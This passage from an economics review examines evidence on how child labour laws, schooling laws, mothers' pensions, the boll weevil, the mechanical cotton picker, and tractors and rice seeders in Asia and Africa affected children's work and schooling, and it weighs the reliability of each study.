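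Better proof of age also made the laws more effective. *Papers, please!* (Fagernäs, 2014) used census data for 1910 to 1930 and found that minimum-age laws reduced under-age employment twice as much among children born after their state had begun to require birth registration. An earlier version, Fagernäs (2011), found a larger difference outside farming areas. False papers like those sold for $4 would have been harder to sell if the state held a record of the child's birth. This supports Basu's objection, since the same rule had more effect where officials could check children's ages. Applying Moehling's method to the complete records for 1880 to 1910 alone would test more directly whether the period explains the disagreement.

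Manacorda also examined how one child's work affected the rest of the family. He compares two imaginary 14-year-olds in Massachusetts, where the minimum working age was 14. Alex has siblings aged 13 and 15, and Ben has siblings aged 12 and 16. The average age is the same in both families, and each has one other child who may legally work, but a 16-year-old is more likely to have a job than a 15-year-old. In the census, children in Ben's position were less likely to work and more likely to be at school, while parents worked just as much in both kinds of family. An older child's wage therefore seems to have helped a brother or sister stay at school. This is the income channel within a single household, and it means that a law which stopped one child from earning could have made a sibling's wage more necessary.

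### Schooling laws and the growth of high schools

Compulsory schooling began in Massachusetts in 1852 and reached the last state, Mississippi, in 1918. *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (Goldin and Katz, 2003) describes the most common law of the 1920s, which required attendance from 7 to 16 but let a child leave after completing eight grades. A 14-year-old who had completed six could leave with a work permit, but was a truant if he left without a job. Children who worked at home or on farms escaped many of the permit rules. Goldin and Katz conclude that most states were trying to prevent idleness more than to promote education.

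Lleras-Muney (2001), in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, measured how these laws affected the schooling of people who were 14 between 1915 and 1939. She took their completed schooling from the 1960 census and matched each person to the laws in force in their state of birth when they were 14. States changed their laws often enough to allow comparisons between people born in the same state a few years apart. Louisiana, for example, changed its school-leaving age five times between 1915 and 1935, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

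Laws that required one more year of school, by raising the work-permit age or lowering the school starting age, increased completed schooling by about 5 per cent of a year on average. Lleras-Muney converts this to 18 days, using a calendar year; 5 per cent of a 180-day school year is nine days. The average is small because most children already stayed at school longer than the law required. The gains went to people with the least education and may account for as much as 15 per cent of the fall in educational inequality.

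White men and women gained about equally from the laws, but Black Americans gained nothing. States with larger Black populations were less likely to pass strict laws, and teachers in Alabama complained that nobody enforced attendance. Almost all Black children went to segregated schools, where the teaching was worse, so their parents also had less to gain from obeying the law. Many states required young workers to attend "continuation schools" for four to eight hours a week, during working hours. The requirement made them less convenient to employ, but it increased schooling only for white men.

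Attendance laws appear to have had more effect on younger children. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens, in *Compulsory Attendance Laws and Nineteenth Century Schooling*, found that the laws raised enrolment by 2 to 4 per cent among white children outside the South, both in 1880–1900 and in 1900–1920. *Do Schooling Laws Matter?* uses school administrators' records as well as the census, and finds that enrolment and attendance rose when one would expect if the laws were the cause. *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling* (Clay, Lingwall and Stephens, 2021) finds that each year of schooling the laws added raised earnings by roughly 7 per cent, and by more for the lowest earners.

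Changes in schooling and child labour laws contributed little to the growth in high school enrolment. Enrolment rose from 18 per cent of young people in 1910 to 71 per cent in 1940, and Goldin and Katz estimate that the legal changes caused at most 5 per cent of the increase, or less than 3 of the 53 percentage points. They think even this may be too high, because states where schooling was growing for other reasons may also have been more likely to tighten their laws. Their method cannot rule out a larger role for enforcement, which may have improved in years when the law did not change.

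Enrolment and graduation grew fastest where people were richer and more equal, and where there were fewer jobs for the young. Technology also contributed, because electrified factories and newly equipped offices needed educated workers. Manacorda cites an estimate from Iowa that in 1915 an extra year of high school or college raised a young man's pay by about 12 per cent. New machines therefore helped to take teenagers out of work by making schooling more valuable, as well as by changing the tasks that employers needed done.

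### Did states ban what employers no longer needed?

If machines generally weakened employers' opposition to bans, as they may have done in Pittsburgh, legislators could have passed laws that changed nothing. Whaples suggests that states where children's employment was falling may have been more likely to pass laws, and that the laws were largely symbolic. In a 1906 survey that Schuman cites, 63 per cent of employers thought children were of no value to their industry, and 20 per cent wished to employ them. One Connecticut manufacturer said he had removed 400 children from his factories, and that higher output and fewer accidents had more than made up for the slightly higher wages he paid afterwards.

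Southern cotton mills relied on child labour and opposed laws to restrict it. In 1905 reformers in North Carolina proposed to raise the minimum working age from 12 to 14 for girls and for children who could not read, and to ban night work under 14. Three quarters of the state's spinners were under 14. The president of the Cotton Manufacturers' Association declared that every mill would close if the minimum age became 14, and after the industry campaigned against the bill, it received no votes. In South Carolina, mill owners organised a petition in which 3,000 workers declared themselves satisfied and asked "to be let alone". A hundred of the children who signed it marked an X because they could not write their names.

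Parents resisted as well, because they needed the money. When the owner of a New York cannery tried to keep young children out, angry mothers surrounded him and one bit his finger. In a Pennsylvania mining town, boys were working in the mine even though doctors had certified them unfit for school. Miners there were paid by the carload, so a son who helped load coal increased his father's pay.

A study reported at VoxEU tested whether the child labour laws that passed had any practical effect. It compared manufacturing industries across American states between 1900 and 1920, ranking each industry by the share of children in its workforce in 1900. The laws cut yearly growth by up to 2 per cent in the industries that depended most on children, and by 0.1 per cent in the average industry, which suggests that some factories still needed children when the bans arrived. The pattern held under several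 definitions of a child labour law and when the ranking used earlier censuses.

So the laws had some effect in the industries where child labour still mattered, which fits the finding that they restricted it in the less mechanised canneries. The study measures the growth of industries, not the number of children who left them, so it cannot show how much of the decline in child labour the laws caused. But it helps explain why the laws had so many exceptions. Almost all of the burden fell on a few industries, which gave them a strong reason to lobby, as the Pittsburgh bottle makers did.

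Lleras-Muney found no sign that rising education had led states to tighten their laws between 1915 and 1939, so the reverse explanation is also weaker for later years. However, richer states and those with more immigrants did pass stricter laws. That matches the evidence from canning, where economic development often came before the laws.

### Mothers' pensions

Florence Kelley, a former factory inspector, had wanted more than a ban on child labour since at least 1903. She proposed pensions that would work like scholarships, so that widows could keep their children at school until they reached the legal working age. Between 1910 and 1920, forty states passed laws allowing local governments to pay such pensions to poor mothers, mostly widows. Reformers hoped chiefly to keep children out of orphanages, but many also expected the money to replace children's wages.

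Anderson and colleagues found no sign that mothers' pensions reduced child labour. They studied white children living with widowed mothers, the group most likely to benefit, and compared the censuses of 1880 and 1900 with those of 1920 and 1930. Children's employment did not fall more in states with generous pension laws. A second comparison, of 455 counties in seven states, found that it did not fall more where actual pension spending was higher either. The states and counties that became generous had fewer working children to begin with, so there was less room for a fall.

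The payments were probably too small and too rare to let many widows do without a child's wage. At most 60 per cent of the counties that could offer pensions did so. In the counties studied, spending averaged $9.34 a year for each child under 14 in a widow's household, including children whose families received no pension. A child in textiles could earn that much in less than five weeks at the $2 a week that Schuman gives.

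The programmes also had few conditions. No state required children to give up paid work, and only six required them to attend school. New Jersey was one of the six, but in 1918 it had eight part-time investigators, who could not make the six visits a year that the law required. Pennsylvania supervised families more closely and collected school reports at least twice a year.

Families who did receive a pension may still have benefited. A 2016 study by Aizer and others compared the sons of mothers who received a pension with the sons of mothers whose applications had failed. The recipients' sons lived about a year longer, had a third of a year more schooling and earned more as adults. Eli, Aizer and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Run Impact of Cash Transfers to Poor Families*, repeated the work with more families, included daughters, and allowed for differences between mothers who did and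 did not get a pension. All the estimates shrank, and the effect on education disappeared. Adult incomes were still about 7 per cent higher and lives about 1 per cent longer, though the longevity estimates are imprecise. The pensions seem to have helped children later in life without keeping them at school for longer, which is consistent with finding no fall in child labour.

### The federal law of 1938

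Southern resistance convinced many reformers that only a national law would work. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under 14, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918. Congress then taxed businesses that used child labour, and the Court struck that law down in 1922. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. Even in Massachusetts, the first state to make schooling compulsory, voters rejected the amendment in a referendum.

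The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 finally banned most full-time work by children under 16 in the industries it covered, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1941. The Act also limits the hours these children may work and, in its amended form, lets the Department of Labor list dangerous jobs, as the National Academies' *Protecting Youth at Work* (1998) explains. Whaples adds that the Act's national minimum wage made most children too expensive to employ. Employers would hire a child who did less than half of an adult's work only if they could pay less than half of an adult's wage.

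The Act cannot have caused the fall that ended in 1930. It also did little for the children who were still working, because it exempted farm work outside compulsory school hours. In 1930, three quarters of employed boys aged 10 to 15 worked on farms. Federal rules still protect children less in agriculture than in other industries, and the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, is campaigning to end the difference.

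## Cotton farming in the American South, 1890–1970

The federal law of 1938 left children free to work on farms outside school hours, and in the South much of that work was picking cotton. No manufacturer sold a practical cotton-picking machine in quantity until 1948. A generation earlier, a beetle had destroyed much of the crop, so economists can study what happened when children lost work to the beetle and, later, when a machine took over the work of whole families.

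### Picking and the school year

The harvest lasted from September to December. Pickers pulled the fibre from the plant's open seed pods, called bolls, and dropped it into a sack. *Long-run Impacts of Agricultural Shocks on Educational Attainment* (Baker, Blanchette and Eriksson, 2018) reports that anyone over five could do this reasonably well, and that small hands and short stature could even be an advantage. *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, in Invention & Technology, describes children as young as 10 picking 150 pounds a day for a dollar or less.

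In 1910, 34 per cent of Southern children aged 10 to 15 had an occupation, and 87 per cent of those worked in farming. The 1910 census may have overcounted working children in general, but it took place in spring and so missed the harvest, when farmers wanted them most.

School officials shortened the term and scheduled it around the harvest, but the harvest was too long to avoid altogether. In Georgia, attendance was lowest at the start of term, rose through the autumn and levelled off in winter, and this pattern was stronger among Black children. The superintendent of Tunica County, Mississippi, planned to hire an extra teacher in each Black district for the pupils who arrived after picking ended. In Texas, the state superintendent blamed poor attendance in 1902–3 on the high price of cotton and a long picking season.

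### The boll weevil

The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds and lays its eggs in the buds and bolls of the cotton plant, entered Texas from Mexico in 1892 and had reached almost every cotton county by 1922. Within five years of its arrival, a county's cotton output fell by 39 to 50 per cent, according to research cited in *Early Life Shocks, Market Adjustments, and Black-White Inequality* (Clay and Schmick, 2020). Farmers switched to crops such as corn, peanuts and sweet potatoes, which offered less work that children could do.

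Baker, in *From the Field to the Classroom*, used the boll weevil to test whether cotton kept children out of school. A simple comparison of cotton output and enrolment would be misleading, because schooling could also affect cotton output. A farmer whose children go to school may plant less cotton for lack of pickers. The weevil's spread did not depend on parents' plans for their children, so Baker used its arrival in each of 121 Georgia counties to isolate changes in cotton output that schooling could not have caused.

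The boll weevil cut cotton output by about 19 per cent on average. It raised the enrolment rate of Black children by about 4 per cent, or 2.8 percentage points, but had little effect on white children's enrolment. *From the Field to the Classroom* (2015) attributes 30 per cent of the narrowing of the racial gap in enrolment between 1914 and 1929 to the shift away from cotton. The number of teachers and schools did not change when the weevil arrived, so better schools do not explain the increase in Black enrolment.

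Baker and colleagues later looked at how much schooling children eventually completed. They linked Southern-born men in the 1940 census, the first to ask everyone about years of schooling, to their childhood homes in earlier censuses. They then compared men who were 4 to 18 when the weevil reached their county with men who were 19 to 30, most of whom had already left school. The weevil reached different counties in different years, so this is a difference-in-differences design.

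The youngest children gained the most schooling. Those aged 4 to 6 when the weevil arrived completed 0.26 more years if white and 0.36 more if Black. For those aged 7 to 9 the gains were 0.23 and 0.24 years, and there was almost no effect on those aged 16 to 18. The researchers could trace only 28 per cent of the white men and 19 per cent of the Black men, and these came from better-off homes than average. But the findings did not change when the researchers weighted the sample to match the whole population, or when they allowed for compulsory schooling laws or for the new schools the Rosenwald programme was building for Black children.

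The gains of Black and white children were statistically indistinguishable, which conflicts with the earlier finding that only Black children in Georgia responded. Baker had suggested that the difference arose because white families, who were richer, relied more on hired pickers. That may have been true in Georgia but not elsewhere, and the later study covers most of the Cotton Belt. The gains were still proportionally larger for Black children, who started with much less schooling. Among men who were already too old to be affected when the weevil arrived, white men averaged 8.0 years of school and Black men 4.6, so the gains for the youngest group amount to about 3 per cent for white children and 8 per cent for Black children.

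### Less work and less money

These studies come close to isolating the task channel. The weevil removed a job that children did, but it also lowered farm wages and made most farming families poorer. If income alone decided whether children went to school, enrolment should have fallen.

The loss of income did have some effect on schooling. The gains were largest where cotton had occupied about 15 per cent of the improved farmland, and smaller where it had occupied half. Baker and colleagues suggest that farmers in counties that depended moderately on cotton could switch crops easily, so children lost their picking work without their parents losing much money. In the counties that relied most on cotton, families lost more income and found it harder to switch.

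Lombardi (2018), in *Examining the Effect of Economic Shocks on the Schooling Choices*, found a stronger income effect. In census data for 1920 and 1930, Black farm children were more likely to attend school where cotton yields were high, while white children's attendance did not change with the harvest. The result for Black children held when he used weather to predict yields. It appeared only in areas with many fixed-rent tenants, who needed cash or credit after a bad year to keep their land. Families that could not borrow seem to have made up the shortfall by taking a child out of school.

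The two results may differ because the weevil changed what farmers grew for years, while a poor harvest left families with the same crop and less money. This explanation is incomplete, because Baker also found that heavy summer rain, which damaged a single year's crop, raised Black enrolment. Lombardi's data cover only two school years, so Baker's longer series is probably the better guide to the average effect. But both channels may well have operated, and which was stronger would have depended on whether a family could get through a bad year without the child's help.

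Clay and Schmick point out that the weevil also led landowners to end or rewrite tenancy contracts, which had tied many Black families to one farm. Fathers moved and found other work, families had fewer sons, and diets may have improved as farmers grew more food. By 1940, Black men born after the weevil arrived had gained about 11 per cent in wages relative to white men. But Clay and Schmick found extra schooling only among Black men who worked for wages, so schooling cannot explain the whole gain.

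A cotton-picking machine would have had different effects from the weevil. The corn and peanuts that farmers planted in place of cotton after the weevil arrived still needed adult workers, so parents kept some employment when their children lost theirs. A machine leaves the landowner with a full cotton crop and does the work of both parents and children.

### The mechanical picker

In 1948 the manufacturer International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pulled cotton from the plant with rotating, barbed spindles. It was adopted first by growers in the West, who had large, flat fields and dry weather, and paid far more for hand picking. The table combines cost estimates from *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) with adoption dates from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008). Costs are in cents per pound of cleaned cotton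 at 1960 prices.

| Region | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 | Machines picked 10% of the crop by | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

In the Southeast, machines were not consistently cheaper than people until 1961. Until the late 1950s, growers also needed people to thin and weed the crop by hand in spring and summer, so a planter who replaced his workers with a mechanical picker would have had nobody to hoe. Chemical weedkillers removed that constraint, and growers in the Southeast then mechanised faster than anyone else.

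Most of the decline in children's farm work came before 1930, too early for the mechanical cotton picker to explain it. However, censuses taken outside the harvest season would have missed many children who picked cotton. The economist John Cogan attributed much of the fall in Black teenage employment in the 1950s to mechanisation, but Grove and Heinicke cite later work on the role of schooling showing that he had overestimated mechanisation's effect.

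### Did the pickers leave, or did the machine replace them?

Many planters said they bought machines because their workers had gone. Factories and the armed forces had taken people off the land during the Second World War, and wages outside farming kept rising afterwards. In an influential study, Peterson and Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher factory pay and 21 per cent to cheaper machines. In *The Second Great Emancipation*, Holley (2000) also argues that the Delta mechanised after its labourers had moved away.

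The fall in pay for picking is hard to reconcile with this view. If workers had been leaving faster than growers wanted to replace them, growers would have had to offer more, but the real piece rate fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964. A family would have had to pick about 45 per cent more cotton in 1964 to earn what it had earned in 1949, while the amount left to pick by hand was shrinking by over 9 per cent a year.

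Machines were not the only possible cause of falling pay. *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*, a paper on Mexican guest workers, reports that planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas brought in more than 300,000 of these temporary workers between 1948 and 1964. The extra labour probably held wages down. The government also reduced the work available through its Soil Bank programme, which paid growers to take land out of cotton in 1956–58 and again in 1964. The programme removed 4.9 million acres in 1958, equal to 29 per cent of the area planted in 1956.

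Grove and Heinicke tried to separate these causes by estimating the supply of and demand for pickers in 12 states. They concluded that cheaper machines accounted for half or more of the decline in hand picking, and higher pay outside farming for at most 26 per cent. In the Soil Bank years, hand picking fell at more than one and a half times the average rate.

Their estimate of the machines' share depends on how they treat crop yields. It drops to 10 per cent when they assume, as Peterson and Kislev do, that a heavier crop does not make growers want more pickers. That assumption is implausible, so their main estimate is better. But they admit that their data measure the attraction of other jobs poorly. The study also begins in 1949, so it leaves out the wartime departures, which Peterson and Kislev's explanation fits best.

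The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides clearer evidence that losing workers could lead planters to mechanise. The river broke through its levees and flooded 26,000 square miles. Local planters controlled many of the Red Cross refugee camps, where guards forced Black refugees to work and beat some who tried to leave. Many families went north when they got the chance. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar ones nearby and found that the Black share of the population in flooded counties fell by 14 per cent by 1930 and did not recover.

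Planters in the flooded counties had replaced their equipment by 1930, and by 1940 they had substantially more of it than planters elsewhere. Their farms also grew larger. The equipment gap widened for decades. If the flood itself had prompted them to buy newer machinery, the gap should have been widest just after the flood and closed as other planters replaced their own equipment. Land values did not jump after the flood, so planters apparently did not expect to gain from the change. They had fought to keep their workers because cheap labour was profitable, and they mechanised when they lost it.

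Workers' departures and mechanisation therefore reinforced each other. The flood and the war made labour scarce and encouraged farmers to mechanise, and by the 1950s cheaper machines were replacing the workers who had stayed.

### What became of the families

Many of these families had been sharecroppers, who farmed a landowner's fields in return for part of the crop. A sharecropper who had to leave could lose a house as well as an income. Federal farm programmes had already led landowners to remove tenants in the 1930s, and by 1956 tenancy had declined sharply in much of the Cotton Belt, so some of the people the picker displaced were day labourers who had lost their tenancies years before.

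Grove and Heinicke measured the market for hand pickers but could not follow individual families. They cite an estimate that the mechanical picker alone caused at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s. Those who left tended to have more schooling and better prospects than those who stayed, and few went straight from a farm to a factory. Northern wages were higher, but newcomers often settled in segregated neighbourhoods with poor schools and few jobs, and the gap between Black and white unemployment widened. Many who stayed may have fared worse. The old Cotton Belt still had some of the deepest rural poverty in the country when Grove and Heinicke wrote in 2003.

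Segregated schools had left these workers badly prepared for other jobs. Black children in Georgia had a school term about a month shorter than white children's, and fewer of their teachers had professional training. Black men born in the cotton states in 1910 had three and a half years less schooling than white men, by Lombardi's count. The historian Gavin Wright argues that Southern politicians deliberately withheld education from people who might otherwise have left the region. *Black Economic Progress in the Jim Crow South* explains that researchers disagree about how far better schools would have raised Black earnings, because discrimination by employers limited what an educated Black worker could earn. This discrimination also gave parents less reason to send a child to school when they needed help with the harvest.

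The mechanical cotton picker may have helped to bring federal income support to the South. Landowners had long offered loyal workers credit, housing and some protection from violence, and their allies in Congress resisted welfare laws that would have made workers less dependent on landowners. Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, as summarised by Heinicke and Grove, argue that this resistance ended once machines removed the need for a large, cheap workforce. The civil rights movement was changing Southern politics in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much the machine contributed.

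If Alston and Ferrie are right, the aid came only after landowners no longer needed the workers it was meant to help. In the meantime, the federal government funded research into mechanised cotton growing and paid growers to leave land unplanted, while proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed.

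## Tractors and seeders on small farms in Asia and Africa

The mechanical cotton picker took over the biggest job of the year, usually on land that the hand pickers did not own. On the small farms of Asia and Africa, machines tend to take over one task at a time, and most families who use a tractor rent it for a few hours. These farms matter more to today's working children than mills or canneries do, because agriculture accounts for about three fifths of child labour and most of the children work for their own parents, who decide both whether to rent a machine and what the child does that day.

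### From ploughing to weeding

Vos and Takeshima (2021) explain in *Agricultural Mechanisation and Child Labour in Developing Countries* that farmers usually mechanise the heaviest work first. A tractor ploughs the field, while people go on planting, weeding and harvesting by hand, often for many years. The effect on children therefore depends largely on how ploughing by machine changes the later tasks.

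A tractor can reduce the farm work children do, such as weeding, because it breaks up the soil more thoroughly than a hoe, destroying weed roots and killing some pests. But it can also let a family plant more land, which then needs weeding and harvesting. Some machines make a task light enough for a child. A threshing machine, for example, can turn a job that needed a strong adult into one that mainly needs someone to feed in the grain.

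Suppose, with invented figures, that a family can hoe one hectare before the rains, and that the children then spend 20 days weeding it. A tractor cuts the weeding by a third, to about 13 days a hectare. If the family has no more land, the children save a week's work. If it has a second, idle hectare and can plant both with the tractor, the children spend about 27 days weeding.

Much also depends on what adults do with the time they save. A father who no longer has to plough may take over the weeding from his children, so a machine that does an adult's job can still reduce children's work. This could help on farms that can't manage without their children's labour, where cash transfers are less effective, according to research that Vos and Takeshima cite.

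### Tractors in seven countries

Before 2021 there was little evidence on this beyond case studies, such as Self and Grabowski's study of India. Vos and Takeshima used household surveys from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Tanzania, Nepal, Vietnam and the dry farming areas of India. In the latest surveys, 3 to 4 per cent of farm households in Ethiopia and Nigeria used tractors, about 15 per cent in Ghana and Tanzania, a quarter in Nepal, and more than half in Vietnam and the Indian villages.

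The surveys mostly measure children's employment, not child labour. A third of Ethiopian children aged 5 to 14 did farm work in 2015–16, compared with 2.5 per cent of Vietnamese children in 2016. To approximate child labour, Vos and Takeshima counted children who worked more than 14 hours a week and missed some school. By that measure, the rate was roughly 10 per cent in Ethiopia and Tanzania, and below 1 per cent in Vietnam and the Indian villages in the latest surveys.

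For six of the countries, Vos and Takeshima used a fixed-effects method, which compares each child with the same child in another survey year. If a girl's family used a tractor in one survey year but not in the previous one, they tested whether her work changed by more than that of children whose families did not make that switch. Anything about her that stays the same, such as her parents' general attitude to school, cannot distort the result. They also allowed for many things that change, including illness, the birth of a sibling, a parent leaving home or finding a job off the farm, local wages, rainfall and new schools.

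The table gives their estimates in percentage points. Those in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, even by the loosest usual statistical standard.

| Country and machine | Any farm work | Any work, on or off the farm | Farm work and missed school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, tractors, planting season | −16.4 | −15.2 | −7.5 |
| Nigeria, tractors, harvest season | (−3.3) | (−4.7) | −5.5 |
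| Nepal, tractors | −13.8 | −17.7 | (−2.4) |
| India, combine harvesters | −4.3 | (−0.2) | −1.0 |
| India, tractors | (+0.4) | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| Ethiopia, tractors | (−2.0) | (−0.5) | −4.0 |
| Vietnam, tractors | −0.8 | (−0.5) | (+0.7) |
| Tanzania, tractors | (+2.9) | +6.0 | (+0.2) |
| Ghana, tractors | −26.7 | (−8.5) | −31.2 |

The Nigerian results are consistent with the idea that a machine mainly affects children's work on the tasks it does. Children there mostly help to prepare the land, plant and weed, and the tractor had a much larger effect on their farm work in the planting season than at harvest. In India, the combine harvester reduced children's farm work but the tractor did not. The near-zero effect in Vietnam is unsurprising because few children there still worked on farms.

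In Tanzania, tractor use reduced the share of children doing crop work by 3 to 5 percentage points, in separate estimates for each growing season. But children in families that took up tractors became 3.6 points more likely to be mainly responsible for large livestock, and 1.5 points more likely to be responsible for small animals. Vos and Takeshima suggest that where access to school is poor, a machine may shift children into other work. In 2014, over half of the Tanzanian children surveyed had missed at least some school. Families may also have bought animals with extra income from their crops, though the study did not test this.

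Without the fixed-effects method, Vos and Takeshima directly compare tractor users with families who plough with animals. The result is different if tractor users are compared with families who work only by hand. In Ethiopia in 2013–14, 34 per cent of children in households with tractors did farm work, against 39 per cent in households with draught animals and 30 per cent in those that worked only by hand. Children often graze and water the oxen, so moving from the hoe to a plough animal may increase their work, and the tractor may only undo part of the increase. However, these are simple differences between families, and owners of cattle often have more land, which can itself give children more to do.

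### How far to trust the estimates

The largest number in the table, Ghana's 31-point fall in children who both worked and missed school, cannot be right as an average effect. In each of the three Ghanaian surveys, at most about 10 per cent of children in farm households without tractors did both, so tractors could not have reduced the share by 31 points.

Ghana's surveys did not return to the same children, so Vos and Takeshima used a different method there. They relied on instruments, which are factors that affect whether a family uses a tractor but have no other link with its children's work. Their two instruments were whether anyone in the family's community owned a tractor and whether anyone in its district did. But places with tractor owners may also have richer farmers, better schools or more jobs for adults, all of which could keep children out of the fields. The study adjusted for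 distance to roads and markets, soil, family wealth and much else, but it could not adjust for everything. A statistical test found no conflict between the two instruments, but this is weak reassurance because they are nearly the same measure and would probably share any fault.

Some of the other estimates are also too large. In Nepal, the estimated fall in farm work came entirely from girls, whose rate fell by 30 percentage points, although between 19 and 30 per cent of Nepalese girls did farm work in the surveys. In the Indian villages, the share of children working at least 14 hours a week, on or off the farm, fell by an estimated 19 points or slightly less, although at most about 10 per cent of children worked that long. Families who start using a tractor may have had more working children than average, but hardly enough to explain such gaps.

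The method also relies on fewer children than the sample sizes suggest. Nigeria's sample has over 16,000 observations, but only about 4 per cent of farms use tractors, so only a few hundred observations can come from tractor-using families. Nepal's surveys were seven or eight years apart, so only children aged about 5 to 7 in one survey were still under 15 in the next. The method can use only those children to measure how work changed when a family took up a tractor.

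Another problem is that a family that has a good harvest or receives money from a relative may rent a tractor and let its children stop working in the same year. The fixed-effects estimate for tractors would then include an effect that came from the money. Vos and Takeshima themselves think the effect of machines is "likely indirect" and depends on how far they raise family income.

Even so, most of the clear results, which come from several kinds of survey in different countries, suggest that children work less. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Vos and Takeshima conclude that the effects are modest at best and that the likely reduction in low-income countries is under 10 percentage points, which is a fairer reading of the evidence than the biggest figures in their table.

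### Rented tractors in Karnataka

*Mechanizing Agriculture* (Caunedo and Kala, 2021) reports a randomised trial with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Chance decided which farmers got help with a machine, so the winners should have been no better off beforehand than the other farmers. The typical farm had two acres and grew rice, cotton or maize. Farmers scratched a card to see whether they had won vouchers for renting equipment from local hire centres, which sent out a tractor with a driver. Those with less than four acres could win vouchers worth up to 2,100 rupees, enough to rent a common implement for about two hours. Some winners received half the value in cash.

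The vouchers raised the share of farmers who rented from the centres by 30 percentage points, from 11 per cent among those without vouchers. Most of this was extra machine use rather than a switch from other suppliers. Farmers could have spent the vouchers at any point in the season, but they used nearly all the extra machine work to prepare the land.

Most of the labour savings, however, came later in the season, in tasks that people still did by hand.

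| Workers | Days per acre without a voucher | Estimated change with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Men of the family | 14.5 | −2.3 |
| Women of the family | 9.0 | −1.5 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | no clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 |

Only about 0.3 of the 2.3 days saved by men in the family, and less than 0.1 of the 1.5 days saved by women, came from land preparation. Caunedo and Kala attribute the rest mainly to less weeding. Repeated deep tillage leaves fewer weeds, and hand weeding was a common job for women, both hired and family. Ploughing by machine also helps farmers plant in even rows, which makes later work easier to supervise. Men in the family did most of the supervising, and family members whose main job was supervision cut their days on the farm more than others did.

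This is the best evidence that mechanising one step can reduce the work in the next, but the setting favoured that result. The vouchers lasted only one season, so families had little chance to take on more land, and extra land is the main reason a tractor might create more weeding.

The effect on income is less clear. Neither revenue nor profit per acre changed measurably. Income from outside farming grew faster among voucher winners, but Caunedo and Kala give the increase as 3.6 per cent in one part of their paper and 40 per cent in another, and a direct comparison of income levels after the trial could not rule out that there was no difference. Using an economic model, they estimate that the vouchers were worth as much to families as a 7.6 per cent rise in consumption, with two thirds of the gain coming from leisure. Extra leisure does not help a family pay school fees, but a parent with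 a few more free days could do work that would otherwise fall to a child.

It is not known whether any parents did so. Caunedo and Kala recorded whether workers were male or female and hired or family, but not their age, so their results do not show how many of the saved days were children's. The number was probably small, because only one household in eight reported a fourth member working on the farm.

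The trial was also poorly suited to measuring effects on hired workers' pay, because at most 34 farmers in a village received a voucher. Caunedo and Kala found no sign that wages changed. Hired women lost a total of about 14 days of work on the average farm in the trial, which had 3.3 acres.

### Rice seeders in Telangana

Measuring a machine's effect on wages requires changing farming in some whole villages and leaving others alone. Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, did this with rice farmers in Telangana, another Indian state. Farmers there usually raise rice seedlings in a nursery and hire local women to replant them by hand in the flooded field. The women crouch in mud for hours, exposed to mosquitoes, snakes and waterborne diseases. Their wages make up about a fifth of the cost of growing rice and had risen nearly 45 per cent in real terms over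 ten years. Village leaders complained of a labour shortage.

A drum seeder is a simple plastic device that drops seed in rows as a farmer rolls it across damp, level ground. It is cheap and removes the need for transplanting, but it is hard to use well. The farmer has to level the field carefully, delay watering after planting and then flood the field again to control weeds. Shops that rented out tractors did not stock seeders or teach anyone how to use them.

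Brownstone worked with the state government to supply seeders to the councils of 205 randomly chosen villages. The councils rented them out for 250 rupees a day, and the government's farm advisers trained the farmers. The rent from 22 days could cover the cost of a seeder. Brownstone then surveyed about 2,200 farmers in villages with and without the scheme, and telephoned 1,400 women who had signed up for public employment.

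The share of farmers using a seeder rose only from 1 to 4 per cent, and the area planted this way rose from about 14 to 50 acres a village. But transplanting an acre takes about ten days of work, so the extra 36 acres alone would have removed some 360 days of women's work in each village. Larger farmers and those with more schooling were the most likely to try a seeder.

Farmers in the villages with seeders hired 7 per cent fewer days of women's labour per acre. The piece rate for transplanting an acre fell by 6 per cent, from about 5,780 to 5,440 rupees, and the daily wage fell by 3 per cent. Even farmers who kept transplanting by hand spent 7 per cent less on labour. Seedlings must be transplanted within a short period, so farmers normally bid against each other for workers. With a few farmers no longer bidding, the highest wages became less common.

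The 7 per cent fall in hired work is larger than the use of seeders can explain. In the survey, farmers with access to the scheme used seeders on an extra 0.11 acres each, about 3 per cent of their rice land, which should have cut hired labour by about 3 per cent. The survey missed a few very large farmers who used seeders on 20 or 30 acres, which may explain part of the gap. The 7 per cent estimate is also imprecise, and a true fall of 3 per cent would be well within its margin of error. It is safer to conclude that women lost some work and pay than to rely on the exact percentages.

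Brownstone gives two figures for the rise in farmers' profits, and both are correct. The 6 per cent in the abstract is for all crops together, from about $247 to $262 an acre. The 8 per cent in the main text is for rice alone, after limiting the influence of extreme values. Without that adjustment, rice profits rose 9 per cent.

Lower labour costs explain only about half of the gain in rice profit. Farmers spent very roughly 7,300 rupees an acre on hired labour, so a saving of 10 per cent was worth about $9, compared with a rise in rice profit of $18 to $20. The rest came mainly from slightly higher revenue. This increase appears when Brownstone values each harvest at the usual district price, but it is not clear in the sales farmers reported. Brownstone suggests that farmers may have spent part of their savings on better seed. The gain to farmers is therefore probably real, but its size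 is uncertain.

### Landowners' children and labourers' children

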